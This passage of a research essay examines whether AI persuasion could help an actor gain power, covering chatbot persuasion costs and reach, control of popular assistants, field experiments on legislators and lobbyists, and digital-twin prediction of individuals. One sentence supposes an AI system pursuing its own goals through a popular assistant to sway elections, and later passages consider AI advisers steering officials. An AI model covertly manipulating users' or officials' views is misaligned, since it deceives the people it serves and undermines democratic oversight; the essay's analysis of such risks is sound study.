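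The price of advertising is also uncertain. The $50 figure came from campaign professionals, who based it on what they had paid during the 2024 election. In Google's data, the price was $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings. At those prices, advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if they kept just 1% of their effect.

Better models lower the cost, but not enough to change the ranking. In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots' immediate effect on support for the same policy was about 1.5 times the video's. If that advantage also held for the lasting effect, the cost on Prolific would fall from $48 to about $32.

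Two other assumptions make both methods look better than they are. The 5-point lasting effect of video comes from the three-minute film, much longer than an ordinary advertisement. More importantly, Chen and colleagues call the people they count "votes", but the experiment measured support for a policy on college fees. Someone can change their mind about that policy and still vote for the same party, so a vote for a candidate would probably cost far more than any figure in the table.

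### How few people accept the invitation

Getting people to talk to the chatbot may be a bigger obstacle than money. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73, or about one in 113, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. This would cost only about $4 million at the trial's prices, but spending more wouldn't help much once everyone had seen the advertisement and most had ignored it.

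Even this may be optimistic, because a university placed the advertisements and people tend to respond to universities more readily than to other organisations. Prolific is cheaper but much smaller. It had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 of them under the 1% assumption, or about 294,000 at the experts' median guess.

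The political scientist Ben Tappin generalises the point in an essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025). Content that spreads widely often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

The chatbot experiments fit this pattern. AI's immediate effect was less than twice that of professional canvassers. That is a large advantage in a contest between persuaders, but it is small compared with the hundredfold drop from the number of people who see an invitation to the number who accept it. Persuasiveness also has a ceiling, because a message can persuade at most everyone who receives it.

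AI could increase exposure by making content cheaper to produce, but that doesn't give readers more time to read it. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which has not been peer reviewed, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to go on consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that social and personal circumstances influence voting more than AI-generated content does.

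These arguments are convincing for an outsider who has to compete for attention, but weaker for an actor who controls a service that people already use.

### Controlling a chatbot that people already use

Users of a popular assistant start conversations with it themselves, whereas a campaign must first persuade people to talk. In March 2025, six leading chatbots together had an estimated 121 million daily users, and Hackenburg and colleagues now estimate that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. Most of these conversations have nothing to do with politics, but Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British voters a week after the 2024 general election and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters may have used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

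That share is about 15 times the response to the Meta advertisement. In an electorate of 30 million, the advertisement would produce about 265,000 conversations if every voter saw it. If one company ran every chatbot in the country, 3.9 million voters would ask its chatbots about the election. If 1% of them switched from one candidate to the other as a result, the margin would change by about a quarter of a percentage point. If 5% did, it would change by 1.3 points. An AI system that pursued its own goals while working as a popular assistant would have the same audience without needing a campaign budget.

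*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied how far an assistant can sway people who come to it for information. It involved 935 registered American voters, at a time when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were still the expected candidates. Of these, 695 exchanged five messages about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group of 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but the replies from all three favoured Biden.

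Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversations. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a model moved 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, depending on the model. Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among the people who talked to a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This second result is less impressive than it sounds because it doesn't subtract any change in the control group, and it counts anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as his voter, so a neutral person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter.

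Openly taking sides alienated some voters. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, had the largest effect on neutral voters but hardly moved Trump's supporters. Some of them became more committed to him, and the 32 who kept or increased their support came away with a lower opinion of AI. An owner who slanted a popular assistant too obviously could lose the users they most wanted to convert.

By contrast, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no unintended influence in a preregistered experiment in which voters discussed a policy with a model. When the model was not told to argue for one side, the researchers found no shift towards the position they had measured for that model, and they could rule out even the smallest shift they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Telling the model to argue for one side moved attitudes by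 more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. Those conversations accounted for all of the average shift across the experiment, which was 3.5 points towards the model's measured position.

The studies may disagree because they examined different subjects. All three of Potter's models favoured the same candidate, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found that a model can be liberal on one issue and conservative on another. A model may also give a clear position when a survey forces it to choose, yet give a balanced account in conversation.

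Other studies suggest that unintended influence does occur in some settings. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes research in which chatbots' summaries of historical events changed readers' political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the summaries were accurate. Checking summaries only for false statements would therefore miss this influence.

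Findings on accidental influence conflict, but the evidence agrees that models move opinions more when someone tells them to, which matters more to an actor seeking power. A University of Washington experiment is consistent with this. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that researchers gave 299 Republicans and Democrats politically slanted versions of ChatGPT and asked them about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. People have few existing opinions or party positions to rely on when considering such subjects.

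A developer has the means to build in such a slant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after post-training. The raw models were mostly near the political centre, while the finished assistants gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. Nothing suggests that the developers intended this, but the comparison shows that training can change a model's politics considerably and that outsiders can detect a general slant by questioning the model. A slant that appeared only in conversations with certain users would be harder to detect.

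### Whether repeated exposure adds up

Someone who controls an assistant can influence the same people repeatedly, which could offset the decay found in the follow-ups. The nearest existing comparison is probably partisan television, whose owners choose what a regular audience hears over many years. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers and commentators have generally accepted that the effect of one exposure to partisan television fades quickly and that the effects of many exposures accumulate. The paper treats the second claim as an assumption that needs examination.

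A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose each conversation moves a person by $e$ points, a share $r$ of any shift survives until the next conversation, and each conversation adds as much as the first. The total shift then approaches

$$e + er + er^2 + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

If one conversation has an effect of 2 points, roughly what Potter and colleagues found, and 39% of it remains after a month, as in the *Science* study of GPT-4o, then one conversation a month would produce a shift of about 3 points. One a week would produce about 10 points. One a day would produce more than 60, which is hard to believe. Later conversations must add less than earlier ones, because at some point people have heard the arguments and either accepted or rejected them.

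The little evidence from advertising suggests small effects. Acronym's eight months of online advertisements barely changed turnout. But unlike a chatbot, an advertisement can't answer questions. Television also differs from chatbots in ways that could make either more influential. People who watch a partisan channel have usually chosen its politics, so few of them are opponents it could convert. A chatbot that helps with homework and recipes has users across the political spectrum, but most of them may never ask it about an election.

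### Text messages and rival persuaders

Campaigns can also find people to talk to by text. They already send voters billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and an AI can reply to anyone who answers. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert influence operations are reportedly now using AI for two-way text conversations. For campaigns, they cite a July 2026 report by the broadcaster NPR and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The case study is by Convos, a company with an obvious interest in the result. No published randomised trial appears to have tested AI texting in a real campaign, so it is unclear whether it wins votes.

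Texting doesn't remove the problem of exposure either. If a message costs three cents to send and one recipient in a hundred replies, each conversation costs about $3, close to what Chen and colleagues paid on Meta. If one in ten replied, the cost would fall to 30 cents, so a campaign might gain more from a better opening message than from a more persuasive chatbot.

Opponents can use the same tools. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that millions of people already use chatbots both to find election information and to create it. Suppose two campaigns have equally good chatbots, which persuade a share $e$ of the voters they talk to, and that the campaigns talk to shares $q_A$ and $q_B$ of the electorate. If everyone persuaded switches sides, the margin changes by

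$$2e\,(q_A - q_B)$$

If campaigns A and B each talk to 20% of voters, their efforts cancel out however persuasive the chatbots are. If A talks to 20% and B to 10%, the margin changes by 0.2 percentage points when $e$ is 1%, and by 1 point when $e$ is 5%. A larger audience would therefore be more valuable if both campaigns' chatbots became more persuasive.

A larger audience is also harder to match than a more persuasive chatbot. Someone can train a small free model to be more persuasive, but can't easily acquire a hundred million daily users.

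Competition between assistants provides some protection against persuasion by their owners. Aldahoul and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average, so the large providers don't all push in exactly the same direction. Users who dislike one assistant's politics can also switch to another. If people sorted themselves this way, each assistant would mainly reinforce what its users already believed, as Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to do in general.

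This protection disappears if one actor controls every assistant people can use. A single company would find that difficult to achieve in an open market, but a government can ban foreign models and license domestic ones. Nyhan and colleagues say that state control over AI development, which could let a regime build its preferred account of events into the technology, is likely to be one of the main ways AI affects politics. Such a government already has power, so mass persuasion would help it keep power more than gain it.

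## Field experiments on legislators and officials

An actor who can't reach millions of voters could try to persuade the people those voters elected. Political scientists have tested this on sitting American legislators by working with campaign groups and lobbyists who agreed to contact only a randomly chosen part of a legislature. In several trials the researchers could measure what legislators did in office, such as how they voted, rather than what they said in a survey. Messages from constituents raised support for bills by 12 and 20 percentage points in two trials, while briefings from lobbyists had no detectable effect in four others.

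### Getting a meeting

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked for meetings with 191 members of the US House of Representatives. All belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) a bill to ban a certain chemical. About a dozen CREDO members in each district had agreed to attend, and all of them had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email that described the attendees as donors. The emails to the other 127 offices described them only as constituents.

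The donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, the most senior employee, in 12.5% of offices. The constituents did so in 2.4%. These percentages represent eight offices and three offices, but chance would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred. The label made little difference to whether an office granted any meeting at all, which 48.4% did for donors and 43.3% for constituents. (One sentence of the paper gives 51.6% and 56.7%, but its table shows that those are the offices that granted no meeting.)

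Better access didn't visibly change anyone's position. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, with the same share in both groups, and several offices that never answered the emails ended up supporting it. With so few cosponsors, the trial could easily have missed an effect. It shows that donors get to speak to more senior people, but not whether the donors persuade them.

The trial also shows roughly how much staff shield politicians from outsiders. Of the 55 offices that agreed to meet constituents, 52 sent only an employee. Kalla and Broockman point out that a more insistent group would have got more meetings, since they limited the requests to two emails. But a stranger with an excellent argument will usually have to make it to an assistant, who may not pass it on.

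Legislators also ignore information that ought to interest them. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' policy opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in one study and 2.3% in the other. The legislators who did look were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions than the rest. In Zaller's terms, few legislators received the information, and those who did don't seem to have accepted it.

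### Hearing from constituents

An earlier trial had a much more encouraging result. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the state legislature in 2008. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

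The two trials differed in several ways that could explain the conflict. The New Mexico legislators got the figures directly and didn't have to visit a website. The figures also concerned proposals they were about to vote on, whereas the later summary came from a national survey taken in 2016. The trials also measured different things, and a legislator can follow a poll on one bill without becoming a better judge of public opinion in general.

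If persuaded legislators go on to persuade their colleagues, an actor could influence a whole chamber through a few of its members. The political scientist Alexander Coppock reported in 2014 that this had happened in New Mexico. He estimated that information given to some legislators had also affected others who were ideologically close to them, nearly doubling its total effect. He later found that his computer code had mistakenly treated all legislators as equally close. In a correction, *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016), he concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that the effect had spread between legislators.

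A Michigan trial tested whether phone calls from constituents could change legislators' votes. In 2011 a health charity was campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm called voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or none. On the final vote, legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

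More calls didn't produce more votes. Daniel Bergan suggests a reason in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015): state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills, so a handful of calls may be enough to influence them. He would expect a smaller effect on a famous and divisive issue, because few people were following this bill and the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it. Voters seem to follow a similar pattern, since campaign contact moves them more on ballot measures than in contests between a Democrat and a Republican.

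Bergan found an even larger effect in an earlier trial in New Hampshire, where constituents emailed legislators in support of bills to ban smoking in workplaces. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, he said in *Ask the expert* on MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site. The forum essay *Writing your representatives* adds that each legislator received only about three emails. Such a large effect from so few emails is more plausible because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

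Both estimates may be too high, because legislatures are small. The formula for the size of a voter trial can be turned around to give the smallest effect that a trial would usually detect:

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

With 100 legislators in each group and an evenly divided vote, $d$ is about 0.20, or 20 percentage points. If the true effect were 5 points, the result would usually not be statistically significant. It would be significant only if chance raised the estimate to at least 14 points, nearly three times the true effect. Bergan and Cole could detect smaller effects because they adjusted for legislators' voting records, but a significant result from a small trial is still likely to be an overestimate.

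Even half of the Michigan effect would be useful to someone seeking power. If 22 calls to each member of a 100-seat chamber won six extra votes, the persuader would have needed 2,200 willing callers, whereas changing a national election can take hundreds of thousands of converts. This method falls between the aggregate and targeted routes because it uses a small number of ordinary people to influence a few powerful ones. However, in each trial it won legislators' votes on only one bill, and neither trial shows that it could win their general loyalty.

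Influencing legislators through messages also becomes harder at higher levels of government. *Writing your representatives* cites an estimate that members of the US Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so three emails would hardly be noticed. The essay extrapolates from the two trials to estimate that a campaign would need about 19,000 messages for a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. That estimate is based on two bills in two states and many assumptions, but it gives some idea of how quickly the effect could shrink.

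### What happens when messages become cheap

An AI system could write thousands of different letters to a legislator in the voices of different constituents. But a constituent's letter influences a legislator partly because somebody took the trouble to write it. Bergan argues that such contact shows how committed a person is to an issue. Letters no longer show that commitment if anyone can produce a thousand of them for a few dollars.

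Email has already made it almost free to send a legislator another message. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that legislators therefore learn little from the number of messages, and that what matters is whether they trust the source. In a survey of state legislators, receiving more messages did not change their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. In Michigan, legislators assigned 65 calls also seemed to respond less than those assigned 22 or 33, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

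An actor might therefore succeed with fake constituents at first, while offices still assume that a personal letter comes from a real person. After that, legislators would have reason to discount written messages, even from genuine constituents. People who can prove their identity or turn up in person would then have an advantage that better writing couldn't overcome.

Officials also judge people who disagree with them more harshly. In two online surveys described by Bergan, the political scientists Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to judge a letter from a fictional constituent. The policymakers rated the writer as less knowledgeable if the letter opposed their own view. Bergan and two colleagues then showed elected local officials an email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer gave lower ratings on all five questions, including how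 sincere the writer was and how well the writer represented the community.

When the email summarised and cited a study, officials were more willing to accept that the writer understood the subject. This resembles the finding that facts make chatbots more persuasive, but the officials were rating the writer, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds about the minimum wage. Correcting a politician's factual mistake doesn't necessarily change their opinion. According to a podcast summary from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that their opinions stayed the same after he corrected them.

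### The same briefing from a lobbyist and a staff member

Unlike most constituents, lobbyists have expert knowledge and regular contact with legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials conducted with three lobbyists between 2016 and 2018. One was a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' benefits in a southern state. The other two, in a northern state, were a college's lobbyist and the president of an association of colleges. Each gave legislators technical information about pending bills or budget items, such as what a programme cost and how many people it helped.

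| Trial | How the lobbyist made contact | Sign of support | Support without the briefing | Support with it | Adjusted effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Meeting in the legislator's office | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
| North, 2016 | Two emails | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
| North, 2017 | Email and letter | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
| North, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

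None of the effects is distinguishable from zero. The estimates from the first three trials are precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 3 points. The estimate from the last trial is less certain than it looks, because no legislator in either group tweeted. Even if the briefing had made 3% of legislators tweet, a group of 96 would produce no tweets about one time in 20.

The tweets are a weak test of influence. In the first two northern trials, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research only to some, so the comparison measures only what the research added to the request. A legislator persuaded by the research could also have helped privately without tweeting. The southern trial is better evidence, since the advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and cosponsoring a bill is a formal act.

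In that trial, a non-partisan member of the legislature's staff also gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators. These legislators supported the bills 26.7% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than legislators who heard from nobody. Camp and colleagues conclude that information that is useless coming from a lobbyist can be persuasive when a trusted insider provides it.

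The trial supports this conclusion only weakly. By chance, the staff member had been assigned more than his share of two popular bills. After adjustment for this, the effect fell to 4.0 points, with an interval from about −2 to 10, and the gap between the staff member and the lobbyist isn't statistically significant either. Better evidence comes from a similar trial that Adam Zelizer ran the year before with the same staff member, which raised cosponsorship by about 5 points from a baseline of nearly 10%. So there is fair evidence that this one staff member influenced legislators, but less evidence that he was more effective than the lobbyist.

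Two other trials that Camp and colleagues describe also suggest that the relationship matters. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists spoke to legislators' staff about an education budget. Doing this over dinner increased public support from the legislators by 12 percentage points, but doing it in the capitol building had no reliable effect.

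Staff can therefore keep outsiders from reaching a politician, but anyone they already trust may reach the politician through them. An AI system that prepares an office's briefings would start in a position more like the staff member's than the lobbyist's. We don't know whether legislators would trust it as much, since part of the staff member's influence may have come from being known as non-partisan.

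Lobbying may also work mainly at stages that these trials didn't test. The lobbyists made contact after the content of the bills was largely settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence when someone is drafting a bill or deciding which problems to take up. An AI assistant that writes the first draft of a policy could influence it in the same way, without persuading anyone to change position.

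### From state legislators to heads of government

The targeted route depends on people at the top of an institution, and some of these trials left them out. In the northern state, the college's lobbyist excluded a handful of party leaders because he needed to be certain of lobbying them. The 2018 trial excluded chamber leaders and the heads of important committees. The results of these trials therefore come from ordinary members. The lobbyist's choice suggests that he thought lobbying the leaders was worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that it worked.

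The decisions were also small. Legislators voted on bullying and smoking, put their names to veterans' bills or posted a tweet. None had to decide whether to hand over command of an army or exempt a company from oversight. An official facing such a decision would probably consult more people and take longer.

The trials also don't show which officials are easiest to persuade. Bergan and Cole checked whether ten characteristics, including party, sex, ideology and the closeness of the last election, changed the effect of the calls. Only the result for Republicans stood out, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons. The average effect of 12 points could mean either that every legislator became slightly more likely to vote yes, or that about one in eight changed their vote and the rest were unaffected.

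A senior politician also hears from several advisers who disagree. The effect of this can be worked out for an idealised official who weighs advice by how often each adviser has been right. Suppose the official starts with a probability $p$ that an order is justified. One adviser, who is right a share $a$ of the time, says that it is. Another, who is right a share $b$ of the time and judges independently, says that it isn't. The official's odds then become

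$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

If an official starts at 30% confidence and an AI adviser that has been right 90% of the time recommends the order, the official's confidence rises to 79% when nobody objects. If an aide who is right 80% of the time objects, it rises only to 49%. If a second, equally reliable aide also objects, it falls to 19%, below the starting point, because the two aides together outweigh the more reliable AI.

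Real officials don't do this arithmetic, and they may trust an adviser for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But the example shows how much rival advisers, whom the chatbot experiments left out, can matter. These advisers would offer less protection if they relied on the same AI for their own analysis, because they might not object at all.

Camp and colleagues give a more general reason to expect small effects, which statisticians call the *piranha problem*. Party leaders, donors, journalists, colleagues and constituents all try to influence the same vote. If their influences were all large, consistent and independent of one another, legislators' positions would change far more than they do. Most attempts must therefore fail most of the time. To succeed more often, a persuader would need to displace the others or wait for a decision they were neglecting, as they largely were in Michigan.

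None of the trials of votes, meetings and cosponsorship described here used a language model, so estimating how well an AI would persuade a minister requires combining them with the chatbot experiments on the public. Supplying more facts seems to explain much of AI's advantage in persuading the public, but facts from a well-connected lobbyist didn't make legislators more likely to support his bills.

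## Tests of how well individuals can be predicted

Someone who wants to persuade a particular minister would like to know in advance which argument will work. Heninger and Johnson give chaos as one reason this may be impossible. Other researchers have collected as much information about people as they could and tested what they could predict from it. Current methods predict the average result of a survey experiment quite well and a person's answers to familiar survey questions moderately well, but they are much worse at predicting who will change their mind.

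### Forecasting single lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000 (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. The variables came from psychological tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and the children.

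The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They saw the outcomes for half of the families so that they could train their models, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had never seen. The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

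where "average" is the mean outcome among the training families. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who ignores all the data and predicts the average for every child scores 0, and anyone who does worse than that gets a negative score.

The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared errors, 0.2 means that the typical error was only 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

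More ingenious methods would probably not have improved the predictions much. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth, and they all made large errors on the same few families. For evictions, job losses and job training, these were mostly the families that had experienced the event. A persuader faces a similar problem if the person they need is one of the few who would say yes.

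To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divided the expected error of any forecast into two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \underbrace{\text{variance among people with identical data}}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\text{squared error in estimating their average}}_{\text{learning error}}$$

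No algorithm can reduce the first part, because it comes from people who look the same in the data but turn out differently. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but after the last survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles got much worse grades than predicted because he was attending online school from the basement and playing video games during the one term that counted. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

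The second part of the error is large because people's circumstances can combine in so many ways. Even if each of the 12,942 variables could take only two values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so a model has to guess about most combinations from people who are only roughly similar. Adding variables can reduce the first part of the error but makes this problem worse. The interviews didn't reveal a handful of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

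A persuader usually has an easier task because there is less time for events such as a death in the family or a move to the basement. Six years passed between the last survey and the outcome, while a minister may decide next week. Learning error, however, could be larger for a minister than for a teenager, because a country has only one defence minister at a time and a model trained on the general public may be a poor guide to how that person makes decisions.

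### Simulating the average person

Researchers can also make forecasts by asking a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 play the participants, showed it the materials from each version of an experiment, and subtracted its average answer in one version from its average in another. They therefore predicted average effects, not any individual's response.

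Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, which matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. Memorization alone can't explain this, since the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended.

A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but the model could still have got their sizes wrong. If every prediction were exactly three times too large, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The later version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that GPT-4 systematically exaggerated the effects. Correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A campaign could use such a model to choose which of fifty messages to test first, but shouldn't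 trust its estimate of how many votes the winning message would gain.

The forecasts are also less reliable outside surveys and for particular groups of people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments and with differences in effects between demographic groups, such as men and women. *The AI interviewer*, a review and evaluation of models that conduct interviews, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Targeting relies on interactions because it assumes an argument works better on some people than on others.

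*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a better result for field experiments. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 of them with 78% accuracy, although it did less well on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. This need not contradict the low correlations, because a model can often predict an experiment's outcome correctly but get the size of the effect wrong. The experiments also came from well-known economics papers, which may have been in the model's training data.

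### Simulating a particular person

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) observes that matching the summary figures for a population doesn't guarantee a match with the people in it. Suppose three people on a committee of ten support a proposal, and a simulation also predicts three supporters. The total is right even if all three predicted supporters are actually opponents.

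Researchers have tried to build simulations of specific people, often called *digital twins*, by giving a language model detailed information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects ranging from their childhood to their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and answered the main questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, then plays that person and predicts their answers to 150 questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Those questions are left out of what it reads.

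Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and compared 164 responses with those of the twins. The studies covered topics including sharing news articles, applying for jobs and online privacy. Both teams predicted people's answers rather than changes in their opinions.

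| What the forecaster knew about the person | Park: share of answers exactly right | Peng: closeness of answers (1 = identical) | Peng: correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, random guessing | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, best general guess | 59.3% | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Everything collected | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Park's study uses the most common answer in the sample as the general guess in the second row, and Peng's uses the language model's answer when it has no information about the person.

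People don't always agree with themselves, so 100% isn't a realistic target for Park's simulations. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which sounds close to perfect, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between that crude guess and the person's own consistency the simulation covered:

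$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67$$

By this measure, the model learned roughly two-thirds of what could be known about how a person's answers would differ from the usual ones when it was given two hours of conversation and a set of surveys. Demographic details added almost nothing.

Peng's twins did much worse. Knowing 500 answers made them no more accurate than knowing 14 demographic facts, although it did help them somewhat to tell people apart. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ would let a twin put two randomly chosen people in the right order with probability

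$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is about 56% when $r$ is 0.197, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The correlations were lower still for political questions. In 154 of the 164 comparisons, the twins' answers also varied less than the real people's, because the twins stayed too close to what the model would have said for anyone.

The gap seems more likely to come from the questions than from the models. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't give better results. Park's questions were closer to what the participants had already talked about. In their interviews, participants had directly answered about one question in ten, and had given the model something to infer the answer from for about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to new situations. If this explains the gap, an AI could often work out a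 minister's position on a subject close to ones the minister has discussed at length, but would have much more trouble predicting the minister's reaction to an unfamiliar proposal.

A simulation can also look more accurate than it is when it is tested on a famous experiment. Many people stick with whatever option is already selected for them, and Peng and colleagues found that the twins reproduced this habit in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The twins had probably learned the classic result from their training data.

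Park and colleagues found another limit when they asked people to make choices with real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. The full interview and surveys didn't improve these predictions at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was room for better predictions. The model predicted more calculating choices than people made. This result suggests that a model can learn what people say about themselves without learning what they do when something is at stake, which could be a problem for someone trying to influence an official's decision.

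### Predicting a change of mind

Persuasion depends on how a person's view changes, and the most direct test so far of predicting such changes gave the weakest results. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment in which 341 people rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw what several others thought of it, and could then revise their rating. Twelve language models went through the same steps, each playing one participant at a time.

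The correlation between a model's first rating and the person's was at most 0.31, and the correlation between their changes of mind was weak for every model. Most of the models also changed their ratings more than people did and moved further towards the rest of the group. For people, the correlation between how far they started from the group and how far they moved towards it was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and averaged 0.47 for the six models that didn't reason step by step.

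The test put the models at some disadvantage. They were given only each person's demographic details and scores on five personality traits, which Park and Peng both found to be a weak basis for prediction, and all twelve were free models that the researchers could run themselves. A leading model given a two-hour interview with each person might do better. The participants also read other people's ratings and reasons rather than talking to someone who was trying to persuade them.

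Changes are inherently harder to predict than answers, because a change is the difference between two imprecise measurements. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the variation in people's ratings reflects real differences between them and the rest is noise, and the ratings before and after a conversation have a correlation of $c$. The share of the variation in measured changes that is real is then

$$\frac{\rho - c}{1 - c}$$

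With $\rho = 0.8$ and $c = 0.7$, this is one-third. Even forecasts that exactly matched each person's true change would have a correlation of just 0.58 with the measured changes. Noise in the human data may therefore explain part of the models' failure, but it would also make it hard for a persuader to tell whether their forecasts were any good.

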